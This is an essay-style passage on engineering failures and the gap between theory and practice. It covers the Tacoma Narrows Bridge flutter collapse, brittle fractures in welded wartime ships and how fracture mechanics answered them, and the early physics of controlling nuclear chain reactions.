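Moisseiff designed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in the 1930s. According to Song, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Vertical and torsional vibrations before the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge*, its bending stiffness was about 31.5 billion newton-metres squared, its two cables together carried a tension of about 117 million newtons, and its span was 853 metres. The girders therefore supplied only about 1.5 per cent as much resistance as the cables. Trusses three times as deep, with the same amount of steel along the top and bottom, would have been about ten times as stiff but would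 still have supplied only about 15 per cent. A designer who saw this result would naturally question whether the deeper trusses were worth their cost.

The calculation is correct for a load that stays still or moves slowly, but it leaves out twisting and forces that depend on the deck's motion. Deep open trusses had let some of the wind pass through and, with suitable bracing, had helped to keep decks from twisting. Designers had never calculated these benefits, so they did not notice losing them when they used the calculation to justify leaving out the trusses.

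### Tacoma Narrows

Clark Eldridge, an engineer for the state of Washington, designed a bridge across the Tacoma Narrows with trusses 25 feet deep. It would have cost $11 million. Moisseiff replaced the trusses with solid steel girders 8 feet deep and cut the cost to $6.4 million. The main span was 2,800 feet long, 350 times the depth of the girders and 72 times the width of the deck. According to STRUCTURE, a magazine for structural engineers, the span was about three and a half times lighter than the Golden Gate Bridge's and more than twice as slender for its depth. The designers allowed for the steady sideways push of a 120 mph wind.

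The deck began to rise and fall in waves while workers were still building it, and people nicknamed the bridge Galloping Gertie. After it opened on 1 July 1940, observers recorded waves 48 inches high in winds of only 3 to 4 mph, but at other times the deck stayed still in winds of up to 35 mph. Engineers tied the girders down with cables, fixed slanting stays between the main cables and the deck at mid-span, and installed hydraulic dampers to absorb the motion, but the deck kept moving. Engineers had seen this sort of movement on other bridges, where similar dampers had worked better, and they regarded it as a nuisance. According to STRUCTURE's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940*, nobody believed the bridge was unsafe.

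The state's toll bridge authority asked F. B. Farquharson, an engineering professor at the University of Washington, to study the problem. He tested models in a wind tunnel and recommended curved shields along the girders to smooth the airflow. The authority approved them in early November 1940, too late to install them.

On the morning of 7 November the wind rose from 38 to 42 mph. Farquharson was at the bridge and saw the deck moving up and down about 38 times a minute, with a total movement of 3 feet, in a pattern of eight or nine short waves. Just after ten o'clock the motion suddenly changed to twisting, with one half of the span tilting one way while the other half tilted the opposite way, up to 45 degrees from level. The pace dropped to about 14 cycles a minute, and Farquharson later timed it at 12.

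The bridge withstood this for about an hour. At 11:02 a 600-foot length of roadway fell into the water, and most of the remaining main span followed about six minutes later. Three people on the bridge crawled to safety. A dog in an abandoned car was the only casualty. Olson, Wolf and Hook (2015) found in *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse* that the well-known videos show the twisting 50 per cent too fast, because technicians assumed the wrong camera speed when they converted the film.

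### Why resonance is the wrong explanation

*Resonance* occurs when something repeatedly pushes a structure at the rate it naturally vibrates, as when a parent pushes a child on a swing. In 1831 soldiers marching in step brought down a suspension bridge at Broughton in England, and the British Army afterwards told troops to break step on bridges. Two days after the Tacoma collapse, the New York Times gave resonance as the cause, and physics textbooks repeated this for decades.

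A steady wind has no rhythm of its own, but air flowing past a blunt object breaks into a regular series of swirls, or vortices, that peel away from the top and bottom in turn. Each one tugs on the object. The rate at which this happens is

frequency = Strouhal number × wind speed / depth of the object

The Strouhal number depends on the object's shape and is about 0.11 for a deck like Tacoma's. At 42 mph (18.8 metres a second), with girders 2.44 metres deep, the deck would shed vortices at 0.11 × 18.8 / 2.44, or about 0.85 cycles a second, which some accounts round up to 1. The bridge was twisting at 0.2 cycles a second, less than a quarter of the calculated rate. The two frequencies would have matched in a wind of about 10 mph, and the resonance should have faded as the wind grew stronger.

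Resonance does help to explain the earlier vertical motion, which had a frequency of about 0.6 cycles a second. Vortices can synchronise with a structure's own vibration when the two frequencies are fairly close, an effect called *lock-in*. Song and colleagues simulated the whole bridge, starting from rest, in a wind of 18 metres a second. They found that lock-in produced vertical waves much like those on record, which grew to a certain size and then levelled off. So the textbook explanation of the collapse is reasonable for the vertical motion, which the bridge had survived for months, but not for the motion that destroyed it.

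### How flutter begins

*Flutter* can occur in a steady wind. When the deck tilts, it changes the flow of air around it, and the altered flow pushes on the deck. If the push comes at the right point in each cycle, the deck gains energy from the wind every time it twists. Green and Unruh, in *Tacoma Bridge Failure* (2004), compare this to a violin string, which vibrates at its own pitch while the player draws the bow steadily.

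Robert Scanlan, an engineer who had worked on aircraft flutter during the Second World War, wrote this as an equation for a short length of deck that can only twist. Let θ be the angle of twist, and let θ′ and θ″ be its speed and acceleration. Then

I(θ″ + 2ζω₀θ′ + ω₀²θ) = ½ρU²B² × [K A₂ (Bθ′/U) + K² A₃ θ]

The left side describes the bridge. I is the deck's resistance to being turned (its moment of inertia per unit length), ω₀ is its natural twisting frequency in radians a second, and ζ measures its *damping*, the friction in joints and materials that makes vibrations die away. The right side is the wind's twisting force, where ρ is the density of air and U is the wind speed. *Observations on Low-Speed Aeroelasticity* (Scanlan, 2002) uses the same convention, in which B is the full width of the deck, ω is the frequency at which it actually oscillates, K = Bω/U, and the wind's force is positive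 in the direction of positive θ. Other authors use half the width or leave out the ½, so their coefficients have different values.

A₂ and A₃ are *flutter derivatives*, numbers that depend on the shape of the deck and on K, and therefore on the wind speed. A₃ slightly changes the deck's stiffness. A₂ matters more, because it multiplies the speed of twisting, just as damping does. Substituting for K turns the A₂ term into ½ρB⁴ωA₂θ′. Moving this to the left side gives the total damping:

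total damping = 2Iζω₀ − ½ρB⁴ωA₂

If A₂ is negative, the air helps to calm the deck. If it is positive, the wind feeds the motion, and flutter begins when the two terms cancel. Since ω is close to ω₀, that happens when

A₂ = 4Iζ / (ρB⁴)

Beyond this point the total damping is negative and each swing is larger than the last. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare show that the growth is exponential. In an invented example, a bridge's own damping halves a twist every two minutes in still air. If the wind's negative damping is twice as large as the bridge's own damping, the twist instead doubles every two minutes and grows from one degree to 45 in about eleven minutes.

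The equation also shows that a stronger deck with the same shape, weight and stiffness would start to flutter at the same wind speed, although it might last longer before breaking. Damping is important too, but engineers can hardly calculate it and have to estimate it from experiments (Carpinteri and Paggi, 2008, *A theoretical approach to the interaction between buckling and resonance instabilities*).

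### What remains disputed

Scanlan and K. Yusuf Billah argued to physicists in 1991 that resonance did not cause the Tacoma Narrows collapse. They attributed it to self-excited twisting, in which the bridge's movement produced the force that kept it moving. Wind-tunnel tests that investigators published only months after the collapse support this explanation. A model of a section of the deck, free to twist, lost energy to the air at low wind speeds and gained energy from it at high wind speeds.

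These measurements show that A₂ changed sign without explaining what the air was doing. In 2000 the Danish engineer Allan Larsen proposed a mechanism. Each time the deck passes through level, a vortex forms at its windward edge and drifts across at about a quarter of the wind speed. The low pressure inside the vortex pulls on whichever part of the deck it is passing. If it takes exactly one cycle to cross, its pulls cancel out over the cycle. If it crosses faster, it adds energy. The critical wind speed is therefore the one at which

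deck width / (wind speed / 4) = time for one cycle

For a deck 12 metres wide that twists once every 5 seconds, this gives 9.6 metres a second, or about 21 mph. Wind-tunnel tests give similar results.

Green and Unruh found that Larsen's model failed at higher wind speeds, including those on the day of the collapse. In their simulations, the vortex stayed behind the windward girder and grew for the first quarter of the cycle before drifting off. During that time it pulled the deck in the direction the deck was already turning. They also found a frame of the original film where dust from the crumbling roadway shows a large vortex crossing the deck. Their formula fits the measured damping better than Larsen's does. However, they based its form partly on their own simulations, and they estimated the error in some simulated values at 30 to 50 per cent.

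Arioli and Gazzola argue that the bridge's structure, not the air, started the twisting. In their model, cables resist large movements differently from small ones, so when the deck moves up and down far enough, energy can suddenly shift from that motion into twisting, even without wind. For vertical motion in nine or ten waves, the threshold is a total movement of 3.3 to 3.8 metres. This could explain why the change was abrupt and why the bridge had survived larger vertical motions in other patterns.

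However, the numbers do not fit well. Arioli and Gazzola say the movements on the day were about 4 metres, but Farquharson recorded 3 feet, or 0.9 metres, shortly before the twisting began. Song and colleagues used the same structural equations and added the wind. Their simulated bridge began to twist when its vertical motion had about 1 per cent of the energy that Arioli and Gazzola's threshold requires. The twisting stopped growing when they switched off the wind partway through, but it still grew when they left the wind on and prevented all vertical motion.

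An earlier article, *The role of aerodynamic forces in a mathematical model for suspension bridges* (Berchio and Gazzola, 2014), proves that adding aerodynamic forces to a simplified bridge does not change the threshold of vertical motion at which twisting starts. The added forces let vertical motion and twisting affect each other, but they do not include the force proportional to the speed of twisting itself. That force, the A₂ term, causes flutter in Scanlan's equation, so the proof does not count against his explanation.

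The simulation by Song and colleagues does not explain why the real bridge took so long to start twisting. Their simulated bridge went from rest to violent twisting in little more than a minute, and they found that flutter could start at 18 to 20 mph. The real bridge had been moving up and down since early morning in winds twice as strong, but did not twist until ten o'clock. It had also stood in such winds before without twisting, so something must have held it back. Song and colleagues left out damping, which would have slowed the growth of the twisting, and the ties that connected the deck to the main cables at mid-span. The official investigators found that the metal band holding the ties to the north cable had slipped, and thought that this probably set off the twisting. The slip let the cable slide back and forth at mid-span, as it must when the two halves of the deck tilt in opposite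 directions.

Most specialists now accept that the wind drove the twisting through flutter, and that a shallow, narrow, light deck was unusually prone to it. They still disagree about what triggered the change to twisting at ten o'clock and exactly how the vortices contributed to the motion, but designers can avoid another collapse like Tacoma's without answering either question.

### What aircraft engineers already knew

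By the time Moisseiff designed the Tacoma bridge, specialists in other fields understood that a steady wind could drive a growing oscillation. Pilots and engineers had seen the wings, tails and bracing wires of aircraft flutter during the First World War, and British and German researchers developed theories of flutter in the 1920s. In 1932 J. P. Den Hartog explained why ice-coated power lines gallop in a steady wind, and in 1935 Theodore Theodorsen, an American aerodynamicist, published a mathematical account of flutter in thin wings.

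That makes the collapse partly a failure to transfer knowledge, like the early tests of the altered soil bacterium. But a bridge designer who had read Theodorsen could not simply have used his formulas, because they assume that air flows smoothly over a thin shape, and air breaks away from the sharp edges of a bridge girder. In the late 1940s Friedrich Bleich of Columbia University tried to apply the wing theory to Tacoma, an attempt Scanlan considers clearly mistaken. In the 1960s Scanlan's own group began by imitating Theodorsen, but soon realised they would have to measure the forces on bridge decks.

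The testing method was the more useful thing to borrow. Engineers could mount a model of a short length of deck on springs in a wind tunnel and see whether it began to twist. Investigators did this within months of the collapse and found a critical wind speed that agrees with modern estimates. The test required no new theory or equipment, so engineers could have run it before construction began. Farquharson was using wind-tunnel models before the collapse, but he started only after the authority had built the bridge and seen it move.

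Bridge engineers had also forgotten earlier failures. Four months after the collapse, J. K. Finch, a professor at Columbia, reviewed more than a century of wind failures and wrote that the movements "were not new--they had simply been forgotten". Leading designers of the 1930s believed that heavy traffic and poor workmanship had brought down the early bridges. The official investigators gave a slightly different explanation, that the profession had not realised that forces known to have wrecked small, light bridges could also affect one as large as Tacoma. A profession can forget within a single generation, and some historians see Tacoma as one of a series of major bridge failures about thirty years apart.

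Moisseiff said he was "completely at a loss to explain the collapse", and his design met the accepted standards of the time. To that extent, the collapse was an epistemic accident in Downer's sense. Ignorance is a weaker excuse for the four months after the bridge opened, when everyone could see that the deck was moving in a way the theory did not predict, but traffic kept crossing it.

### Wind tunnels and measured coefficients

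The federal government appointed the leading bridge designer Othmar Ammann, the bridge engineer Glenn Woodruff and the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán to investigate. In March 1941 they reported that the bridge could safely resist any steady load, including wind, and that it had failed because it was extremely flexible and absorbed little of the energy of its own motion. They doubted that the planned stays would have saved it. They also found some evidence that streamlining the girders would have made the twisting worse, so Farquharson's shields might not have helped.

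The investigators wanted more research, but they thought that engineers already knew enough to build safe suspension bridges and that research would mainly make the bridges cheaper. The replacement bridge at Tacoma, which opened in 1950, supports their view. It has open trusses 33 feet deep, a wider deck, and steel grates in the roadway that let air through. Apart from the grates, it resembles the bridges that engineers built before deflection theory. Engineers first returned to the old protective practice, and a theory that allowed them to use lighter decks safely came later.

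From 1944 to 1954 Farquharson published five reports on the stability of suspension bridges in wind. His group and others built models of existing bridges and found that a section of the Golden Gate Bridge could also twist dangerously. The bridge's owners added bracing to the underside of the deck in the mid-1950s, though in 2002 Scanlan still rated its stability as only marginally acceptable.

Tests of this kind covered one design at a time. Scanlan and his student John Tomko made the results more general in *Airfoil and Bridge Deck Flutter Derivatives* (1971). They mounted a section of deck on springs in a wind tunnel, set it moving and recorded how quickly the motion grew or died away. From this they calculated coefficients such as A₂ at each wind speed. They also tested a wing section to check their method against Theodorsen's theory, and published a short catalogue of values for different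 deck shapes.

To predict how a whole bridge will behave, engineers add up these forces along the span for dozens of patterns of vibration and calculate the wind speed at which one of them will start to grow. For the Akashi Kaikyo Bridge in Japan, whose main span is more than twice as long as Tacoma's, two groups predicted the movements of a 1:100 model to well within 10 per cent. This method meets the definition of a theory used here because engineers can apply it to an unbuilt bridge, although they still have to measure the coefficients. However, the equations treat the forces as proportional to the motion, which is roughly true only when the motion is small. Air also does not flow around a small model exactly as it does around a full-sized deck, and Scanlan complained that engineers usually assumed, without checking, that this made little difference.

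Designers also changed the deck. The Severn Bridge between England and Wales, which opened in 1966, has a shallow steel box with tapered edges instead of trusses. The taper keeps the air flowing more smoothly, and a closed box is very hard to twist. By the standard formula for thin-walled tubes, a hypothetical box as wide as Tacoma's deck, 3 metres deep, with walls 12 millimetres thick, would resist twisting about 40 times as strongly as Tacoma's cables, which provided nearly all of that bridge's resistance. Twisting frequency rises with the square root of stiffness, so at the same weight the deck's frequency would be about six times as high. The critical wind speed is proportional to that frequency, so it would rise from about 20 mph to more than 100, even without the tapered edges.

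The United States now requires wind-tunnel tests for bridges built with federal money. In 2002 Scanlan wrote that no comparable catastrophe had been reported since 1940, although many bridges had still moved in the wind.

### Motions that later practice missed

In June 2000 crowds walked onto the new Millennium footbridge in London, and it began to sway from side to side. The operators closed it within days. Green and Unruh attribute the swaying to another feedback, between the bridge and the people on it. When a deck sways, people adjust their steps to keep their balance, which tends to push it further in the direction it is already moving. Each person cancels a little of the bridge's damping, much as the wind does in Scanlan's equation, so the swaying starts to grow once enough people are on the bridge. Designers routinely checked footbridges for wind and for the vertical force of footsteps,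 but they had little guidance from design codes on sideways forces from a crowd. Engineers installed dampers, and the bridge reopened in 2002.

On 5 May 2020 the Humen Bridge in southern China began to rise and fall in waves, and the authorities closed it for ten days. The bridge opened in 1997 and has a streamlined box deck. Maintenance workers had placed water-filled barriers along the edges, and experts concluded that these had altered the airflow enough for vortices to lock on to the deck's vertical motion. This was the milder of the two problems at Tacoma. Scanlan had warned in 2002 that vortices could still move some box-like decks, and that engineers needed to take special care in interpreting tests on them. A wind-tunnel test covers only the shape of the model, and the barriers had changed the deck's shape.

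## Welded ships that broke in cold water

Before the Second World War, shipbuilders joined most hull plates with rivets. They usually overlapped the plates, made holes through both and hammered in hot rivets one at a time. A welder instead melts the edges together with an electric arc. This takes less labour and less steel, and it suits prefabrication, because workers can weld large sections on the ground before a crane lifts them into place. In 1941 the US Maritime Commission began mass-producing a standard welded cargo vessel, the Liberty ship. Sixteen yards delivered 2,699 of them in four years, as the economist Peter Thompson (1999) reports in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*

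The switch from riveting to welding removed a protection that nobody had designed. A riveted hull consists of separate plates, so a crack usually stops at the first joint because it has no metal to continue through. A welded hull is in effect a single piece of steel, so a crack can cross a weld into the next plate and keep going around the ship. Like the bridge designers who gave up deep trusses, shipbuilders had never calculated this benefit and did not notice losing it.

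### The Schenectady and the Board's count

In January 1943, the new tanker *Schenectady* was docked in Portland, Oregon, after successful sea trials. The weather was calm and the air was 23°F. The deck and sides broke "with a report which was heard for at least a mile", according to an account reproduced in the University of Cambridge's *Fracture*. The crack ran down both sides almost instantly, and only the bottom plating held. The middle of the ship rose out of the water while the bow and stern settled into the riverbed. A shipyard later repaired the tanker.

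The load on the deck was ordinary. TWI, a British welding research organisation, gives the calculated stress as 68 megapascals (MPa), or about 9,900 psi. Purchasing rules required hull steel to withstand at least 58,000 psi in a tension test, so the deck had a safety factor of nearly 6 against breaking in a single pull.

In March another tanker broke in two off New York, and two cargo ships broke up in North Atlantic storms around the same time. In April the Secretary of the Navy appointed a Board of Investigation. Its final report in 1946 covered 4,694 welded merchant ships from the wartime programme and found fractures in 970 of them, about one in five. In 25 ships the fracture went right across the deck or the bottom. Eight ships, fewer than one in 500, were lost and 26 people died, according to Docs Populi's *In defense of Henry J. Kaiser’s WWII ship quality*, which cites the Board's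 figures to defend one shipbuilder's record.

Popular accounts tend to be vaguer and more dramatic. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes that many Liberty ships sank unexpectedly "with many lives lost". Totals also depend on what people count, since the at least 15 ships that had broken in two or been lost by June 1947 include ships like the *Schenectady* that went back into service.

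### Flawed welds, square corners and brittle steel

At first people blamed welding itself. Metal beside a weld shrinks as it cools, but the colder steel around it resists, which leaves stress in the plate. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Proceedings of the Merchant Marine Council* (1945) reports that a research committee advising the Board looked for evidence that this stress had caused the failures and found none.

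A brittle fracture in steel plate leaves a herringbone pattern on the broken edge that points back to where the crack began. In *Investigation of Fractured Steel Plates Removed from Welded Ships*, Williams and Ellinger (1949), two metallurgists at the National Bureau of Standards, used this pattern on plates from 48 ships. Every fracture they could trace had started at a notch, meaning a flaw or an abrupt change of shape that concentrates stress. The bureau, a government laboratory, had reproduced the pattern about fifteen years earlier while studying a broken aircraft part.

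Some of the notches were bad welds. In one ship, the weld metal had not reached the middle of a joint in a girder beside a hatch. The joint cracked, and somebody painted over the crack. The deck later broke across at that joint and at a similar one on the other side, and investigators found red lead paint inside the old crack. In other ships, a welder had briefly touched the electrode to a plate and left a small crater of hard, brittle metal. According to TWI, half of the fractures on tankers of the *Schenectady*'s type began in welds away from any awkward point in the design.

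Many other fractures began at the square corners of hatches or at openings for ladders, where stress concentrates, as it did at the corners of the Comet's windows. One ship had cracked at the same hatch corner on both sides, so a single careless welder is unlikely to be the cause.

The third cause, the steel, was harder to identify because most of it would have passed the tests required when the yards bought it. This kind of plate stretched by more than 20 per cent before it broke in an ordinary tension test, but in the ships it had usually thinned by less than 2 or 3 per cent at the fracture, and the paint beside the break was often intact. Most of the fractures that Williams and Ellinger studied had happened between 30 and 40°F, and none had definitely started above 56°F. They found no sign of fatigue in any of the hull plates.

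In warm steel, layers of atoms slide past one another at the tip of a crack, which blunts the tip and absorbs energy. Cold makes sliding harder, so the crystals may split instead. A sharp notch and a sudden load have a similar effect. The purchase test could not reveal this weakness because the tester slowly pulled a smooth specimen in a warm room.

### The notched-bar test

The Charpy test, which dates from around 1900, measures how much energy a small steel bar absorbs as it breaks. The tester cuts a V-shaped notch in one side of the bar, holds the bar at a chosen temperature for at least 20 minutes, and then swings a heavy pendulum into the opposite side. Breaking the bar takes energy from the pendulum, so the tester can calculate the energy absorbed, in foot-pounds, from how far short of its starting height the pendulum rises.

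Williams and Ellinger usually broke four bars at each temperature and plotted the average energy absorbed against temperature. Warm bars absorbed far more energy than cold ones. They defined the *transition temperature* as the temperature at which the curve crossed 15 foot-pounds. They chose that level partly because the American boiler code already used it as a minimum, and partly to avoid judging by eye whether a broken surface looked brittle.

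They then sorted the plates by their part in the accident. Some contained the start of a fracture, some had broken right through as a crack passed, and some contained the place where it stopped. The plates in the last two groups served as a comparison, because most of them had simply been in the crack's path. Tests on 113 plates, including those in the 1949 study, eventually gave these results:

| Plate's part in the fracture | Number of plates | Average transition temperature | Share of hull plates with a transition temperature below 70°F |
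|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture started here | 30 | 103°F | 9% |
| Fracture passed through | 45 | 66°F | 64% |
| Fracture ended here, or plate did not break | 38 | 56°F | 76% |

The last column leaves out plates with unusual histories, such as collision damage. A buyer could use it to set a threshold. A rule that steel must absorb at least 15 foot-pounds at 70°F would have accepted most of the other plates but rejected 20 of the 22 hull plates in which fractures began. In the remaining two, the fracture had started at a crater left by a welder's electrode.

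The threshold came from experience with particular ships, so it was not a safe guide to very different structures. A test bar less than half an inch thick does not turn brittle at the same temperature as a ship's deck. The result also depends heavily on the notch. When a workshop accidentally cut one set of notches 0.008 inches too shallow, the bars absorbed 56 per cent more energy at 30°F. *The History and Importance of Impact Testing* (Siewert, Manahan and colleagues, 2002) reports that testing procedures did not become consistent enough for general use as standards until about 1960.

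Even so, a version of the test had existed for some forty years before the *Schenectady* broke. *Investigation of Fracture in the T1 Tanker Capitan* (Williams and Meyerson, 1949) includes a letter from the Ship Structure Committee, the Board's successor, explaining that when the yards bought the steel, nobody recognised sensitivity to notches as an important part of its quality. Shipbuilders reasonably believed that steel which stretched in a tension test would also stretch in a ship, and this had held up well enough in riveted hulls. As at Tacoma, the failure happened partly because knowledge had not reached the people who needed it. Metallurgists had a suitable test, but shipbuilders did not know they needed it.

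The plates also gave steelmakers a target. By the early 1950s researchers had a rough formula for the highest transition temperature to expect from a plate's composition. Cutting carbon by 0.1 percentage point lowered that temperature by 30°F, and adding 0.1 point of manganese lowered it by 10°F. Finer crystals also lowered it.

### Rounded corners and riveted straps

Shipyards began making changes before these results were available. In May 1943 the National Bureau of Standards advised the Coast Guard to replace sharp angles in the structure with curves. In August it recommended some kind of barrier to stop a crack once it had started. Yards rounded or reinforced hatch corners and tapered the ends of stiffening members. On many ships they also cut a slot along the deck or side and covered it with a riveted strap. A crack running across the ship would stop at the slot, much as it would have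 at a riveted seam.

The original all-welded Liberty ships had 88 major fractures in about 2,100 ship-years of service, or 4.2 per 100 ship-years. Liberty ships with improved details, with or without straps, had 37 in more than 7,000 ship-years up to January 1950, or about 0.5 per 100. The Victory ships, a later class that incorporated the lessons of the Liberty ships, had no major fractures in nearly 1,800 ship-years. At the original Liberty rate, they would have had about 75.

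An eightfold fall is too large to be chance, but better design may not explain all of it. Crews had also begun to distribute cargo and ballast in ways that bent the hull less, welders were better trained, and much of the later service was in peacetime. The evidence for the straps themselves is more direct, because inspectors could see cracks that had stopped at them. Investigators also learned from these cracks that when the whole deck had been cut through, the rest of the hull could usually carry the extra load as long as the crack did not spread into it. The sharp tip of the crack was therefore more dangerous than the loss of the deck's support.

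The remedies did not make ordinary wartime steel safe. After the war, a tanker broke almost in two at a dock while waiting for a refit that would have included crack-arresting straps. The fracture began at a small weld added after the ship was built, and the deck plate was no more brittle than usual. In December 1948 the tanker *Capitan* broke in two under tow in rough seas. An earlier bump had left small cracks near the top of the hull, and the air temperature had fallen from 69 to about 35°F in half a day. The Ship Structure Committee called riveted straps "only a defensive solution", but knew of nothing else that would help existing ships.

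In February 1952 the tankers *Pendleton* and *Fort Mercer* broke in two in a storm off Cape Cod. Each had the four straps that the rules required, according to the Mariners' Museum, which puts the deaths at nine on the *Pendleton* and four on the *Fort Mercer*. Those 13 deaths are half as many as the Board had counted for the whole wartime fleet.

### Griffith's energy argument and Irwin's stress intensity

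The beginnings of a theory of fracture existed two decades before the *Schenectady* broke. In 1920 A. A. Griffith, an engineer at Farnborough, tried to explain why glass is far weaker than it should be, given the forces between its atoms. He proposed that it contains tiny cracks, and worked out the conditions under which one would grow.

Stretched glass stores energy, as a spring does. A crack relaxes the material around it and releases some of that energy, but making the crack's new surfaces uses energy up. Consider a crack of length 2a through a wide sheet. For each unit of the sheet's thickness,

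energy released = π × stress² × a² / E

energy used = 4 × a × γ

where E is the material's stiffness and γ is the energy needed to make a unit area of surface. The energy used rises in proportion to the crack's length, whereas the energy released rises with its square. Beyond a certain length, each extra bit of growth releases more energy than it uses, and the crack runs without any increase in load. Comparing the rates at which the two quantities rise gives the critical point:

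stress² × π × a = 2 × E × γ

A crack four times as long therefore halves the strength of the glass. But for steel, the formula predicts strengths that are much too low. Even in brittle steel, some metal stretches near the tip of the crack, which can absorb about a thousand times as much energy as creating the crack's surfaces does. The engineer Jim Thomson notes in *Learning from Ignorance* (2013) that decades passed before Griffith's work came into wide use.

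George Irwin, at the US Naval Research Laboratory, found a way around the problem. In 1957 he described the conditions at the tip of a crack with one quantity, the *stress intensity*:

K = stress × √(π × a)

This is the square root of the left side of Griffith's equation. An engineer can crack a specimen on purpose, load it until the crack runs, and record K at that moment, instead of calculating the right side from surface energy. That value is the material's *fracture toughness*, and the engineer can use it for cracks of other sizes, at other stresses, in structures that haven't been built yet.

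Suppose a steel deck carries 100 MPa, about a quarter of its strength in a tension test. If the steel is cold and its toughness is 30 MPa√m, the critical half-length is

a = (30 / 100)² / π = 0.029 metres

or about 29 mm. If the toughness is 100 MPa√m, the critical half-length is about 320 mm. A crack nearly 6 cm long could break the first ship, while the second could survive one of more than 60 cm, which a crew would have a fair chance of noticing. The second figure is only a rough guide, because the formula assumes that metal stretches only in a small region around the tip, and in tough plate that region can be large.

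The equation also shows how the three causes worked together. Cold lowered the steel's toughness, a square corner raised the stress, and a flawed weld supplied the crack. At the *Schenectady*'s average deck stress of 68 MPa and a toughness of 30 MPa√m, the critical half-length is 62 mm, and a new ship is unlikely to have a flaw that big. If a corner triples the stress nearby, the critical half-length falls to about 7 mm. Stress left by welding also increases K, so the Board's research committee may have dismissed it too readily.

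Engineers still needed to know how large a crack might be and how quickly it would grow. In 1966 a steel boiler drum at Cockenzie power station in Scotland broke during its seventh pressure test, at a slightly lower pressure than it had already survived. Inspectors had missed a crack, 33 cm long and 9 cm deep, that dated from the drum's manufacture. Thomson describes how British engineers later assessed pressure vessels for nuclear plants by comparing the size of the smallest crack that inspectors could reliably find, the size it might grow to in service, and the size that would break the vessel.

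The second of these depends on fatigue. In the early 1960s the American engineer Paul Paris and his colleagues found that the growth of a crack in each cycle of loading depends mainly on how far K rises and falls:

growth per cycle = C × (range of K)^m

C and m are constants that engineers measure for each material. Unlike Wöhler's curves, which gave the life of an intact part, this law gives the remaining life of a part that has already cracked. If the deck above has a crack of half-length 5 mm, and waves vary the stress between 50 and 100 MPa, the crack takes about 3.4 million cycles to reach 29 mm and 5.1 million to reach 320 mm, using typical values for steel (m = 3 and C = 7 × 10⁻¹², for K in MPa√m and growth in metres). The tougher steel gives inspectors about 50% more time and a much larger crack to look for.

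### Building on during the war

The shipbuilding programme continued throughout the investigation. In mid-1942 enemy forces were sinking merchant ships faster than yards could build them, according to *Investigation of the National Defense Program* (1944), a report by a Senate committee under Harry Truman. Yards delivered an average of 56 Liberty ships a month over the programme's four years. A one-month halt would therefore have left the fleet about 56 ships smaller for the rest of the war, unless the yards could have caught up later, whereas fractures sank eight of the 4,694 ships.

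Given those figures, the decision to keep building was right, but the officials who made it did not have them. By the spring of 1943 four ships had broken in two within a few months, and nobody knew whether the rate would rise as thousands more entered service. The decision was still defensible because the officials were weighing an uncertain danger against one that was already sinking ships every week. They also investigated the failures while building continued, and what they learned from the earlier ships improved later ones.

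The details are harder to defend. Rankine had asked for rounded shoulders on railway axles a century earlier, and engineers did not need fracture mechanics to know that square corners concentrate stress. Rounding the hatch corners from the start would have taken very little time. Haste probably also made the welds worse. Thompson found that as output per worker rose at Calship, one of the largest Liberty yards, so did the chance that a ship would develop serious fractures. That risk fell on the crews, who had no say in how quickly the yards worked.

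## Nuclear weapons and reactors, where theory came first

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nine years before anyone produced one, and filed a patent for a simple reactor the following year. In 1938 the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explained why. When the first reactor started in December 1942, its builders already knew what drove the reaction, how it could run out of control and how to stop it.

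The builders of nuclear weapons and reactors had a theory before deployment, unlike boilermakers and shipbuilders, so their record is a test of whether having one prevents accidents. The test is imperfect because they worked in secret and in a hurry, first to beat Germany to the bomb and then to keep up with their Cold War rivals.

### How a chain reaction grows

When a neutron splits a nucleus of uranium-235, the rarer of the two main kinds of uranium, the nucleus releases energy and two or three new neutrons. Some of these leak away, other atoms absorb some without splitting, and the rest split more nuclei. The *multiplication factor*, k, is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before, so

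neutrons after n generations = neutrons at the start × kⁿ

The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. At exactly 1 it continues at a steady rate, and physicists call the reactor *critical*. In a graphite reactor, a neutron lasts about a thousandth of a second before it splits another nucleus or disappears. If k were 1.0006 and every neutron appeared as soon as a nucleus split, the number of neutrons would double about every 1.2 seconds and grow more than a million billion times in a minute.

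Reactors are controllable because about 0.65 per cent of the neutrons appear late. Fragments of the split nuclei release these *delayed neutrons* an average of about 13 seconds after the split. They add 0.0065 × 13, or about 0.085 seconds, to the average generation, which makes it about 85 times as long. With k at 1.0006, the number of neutrons then doubles only about every 100 seconds, which leaves plenty of time to push in a control rod. But if k rises above about 1.0065, the reaction can grow without the delayed neutrons, and the operators lose that time. Researchers in Washington discovered delayed neutrons in early 1939, well before anyone needed them to control a reactor.

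### Predicting the start of Chicago Pile-1

Theory showed why k mattered, but physicists had to measure its value. Enrico Fermi's group at Columbia University, and later at the University of Chicago, built stacks of graphite and uranium that were too small to sustain a reaction. The graphite slowed the neutrons, which made them more likely to split uranium-235. The group put a source of neutrons at the bottom of each stack and measured how quickly the number of neutrons fell towards the top. From this they calculated what k would be in an infinitely large stack, where no neutrons could leak out. The first large stack, in 1941, gave 0.87, so a reactor made of those materials could not have worked at any size. Purer materials raised the figure above 1 by the summer of 1942.

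Small boron impurities in graphite made a large difference because boron absorbs neutrons very strongly. Szilard and Fermi asked a graphite manufacturer about contaminants, and its staff found ways to remove the boron. German physicists had the same theory, but they tested impure graphite and wrongly concluded that graphite would not work. Their programme turned to heavy water, which was scarce and expensive.

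In November 1942 a team of about 30 began assembling Chicago Pile-1 under the stands of a university football field. It eventually contained 360 tons of graphite and about 50 tons of uranium metal and oxide. Strips of cadmium, another strong absorber, kept k low while the team added layers.

The team could predict when the pile would become critical because uranium always emits a few neutrons of its own. When k is below 1, each of these starts a chain that eventually dies out, and the total settles at

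neutrons = neutrons from the source / (1 − k)

With k at 0.9, the pile multiplies the source's neutrons tenfold, and at 0.99 a hundredfold. One divided by the neutron count therefore falls towards zero as k approaches 1. As the pile grew, the team regularly removed the cadmium, measured the neutrons near the centre and plotted this reciprocal, which Fermi corrected for the pile's changing size. By extending the curve to zero, he could tell in advance which layer would make the pile critical.

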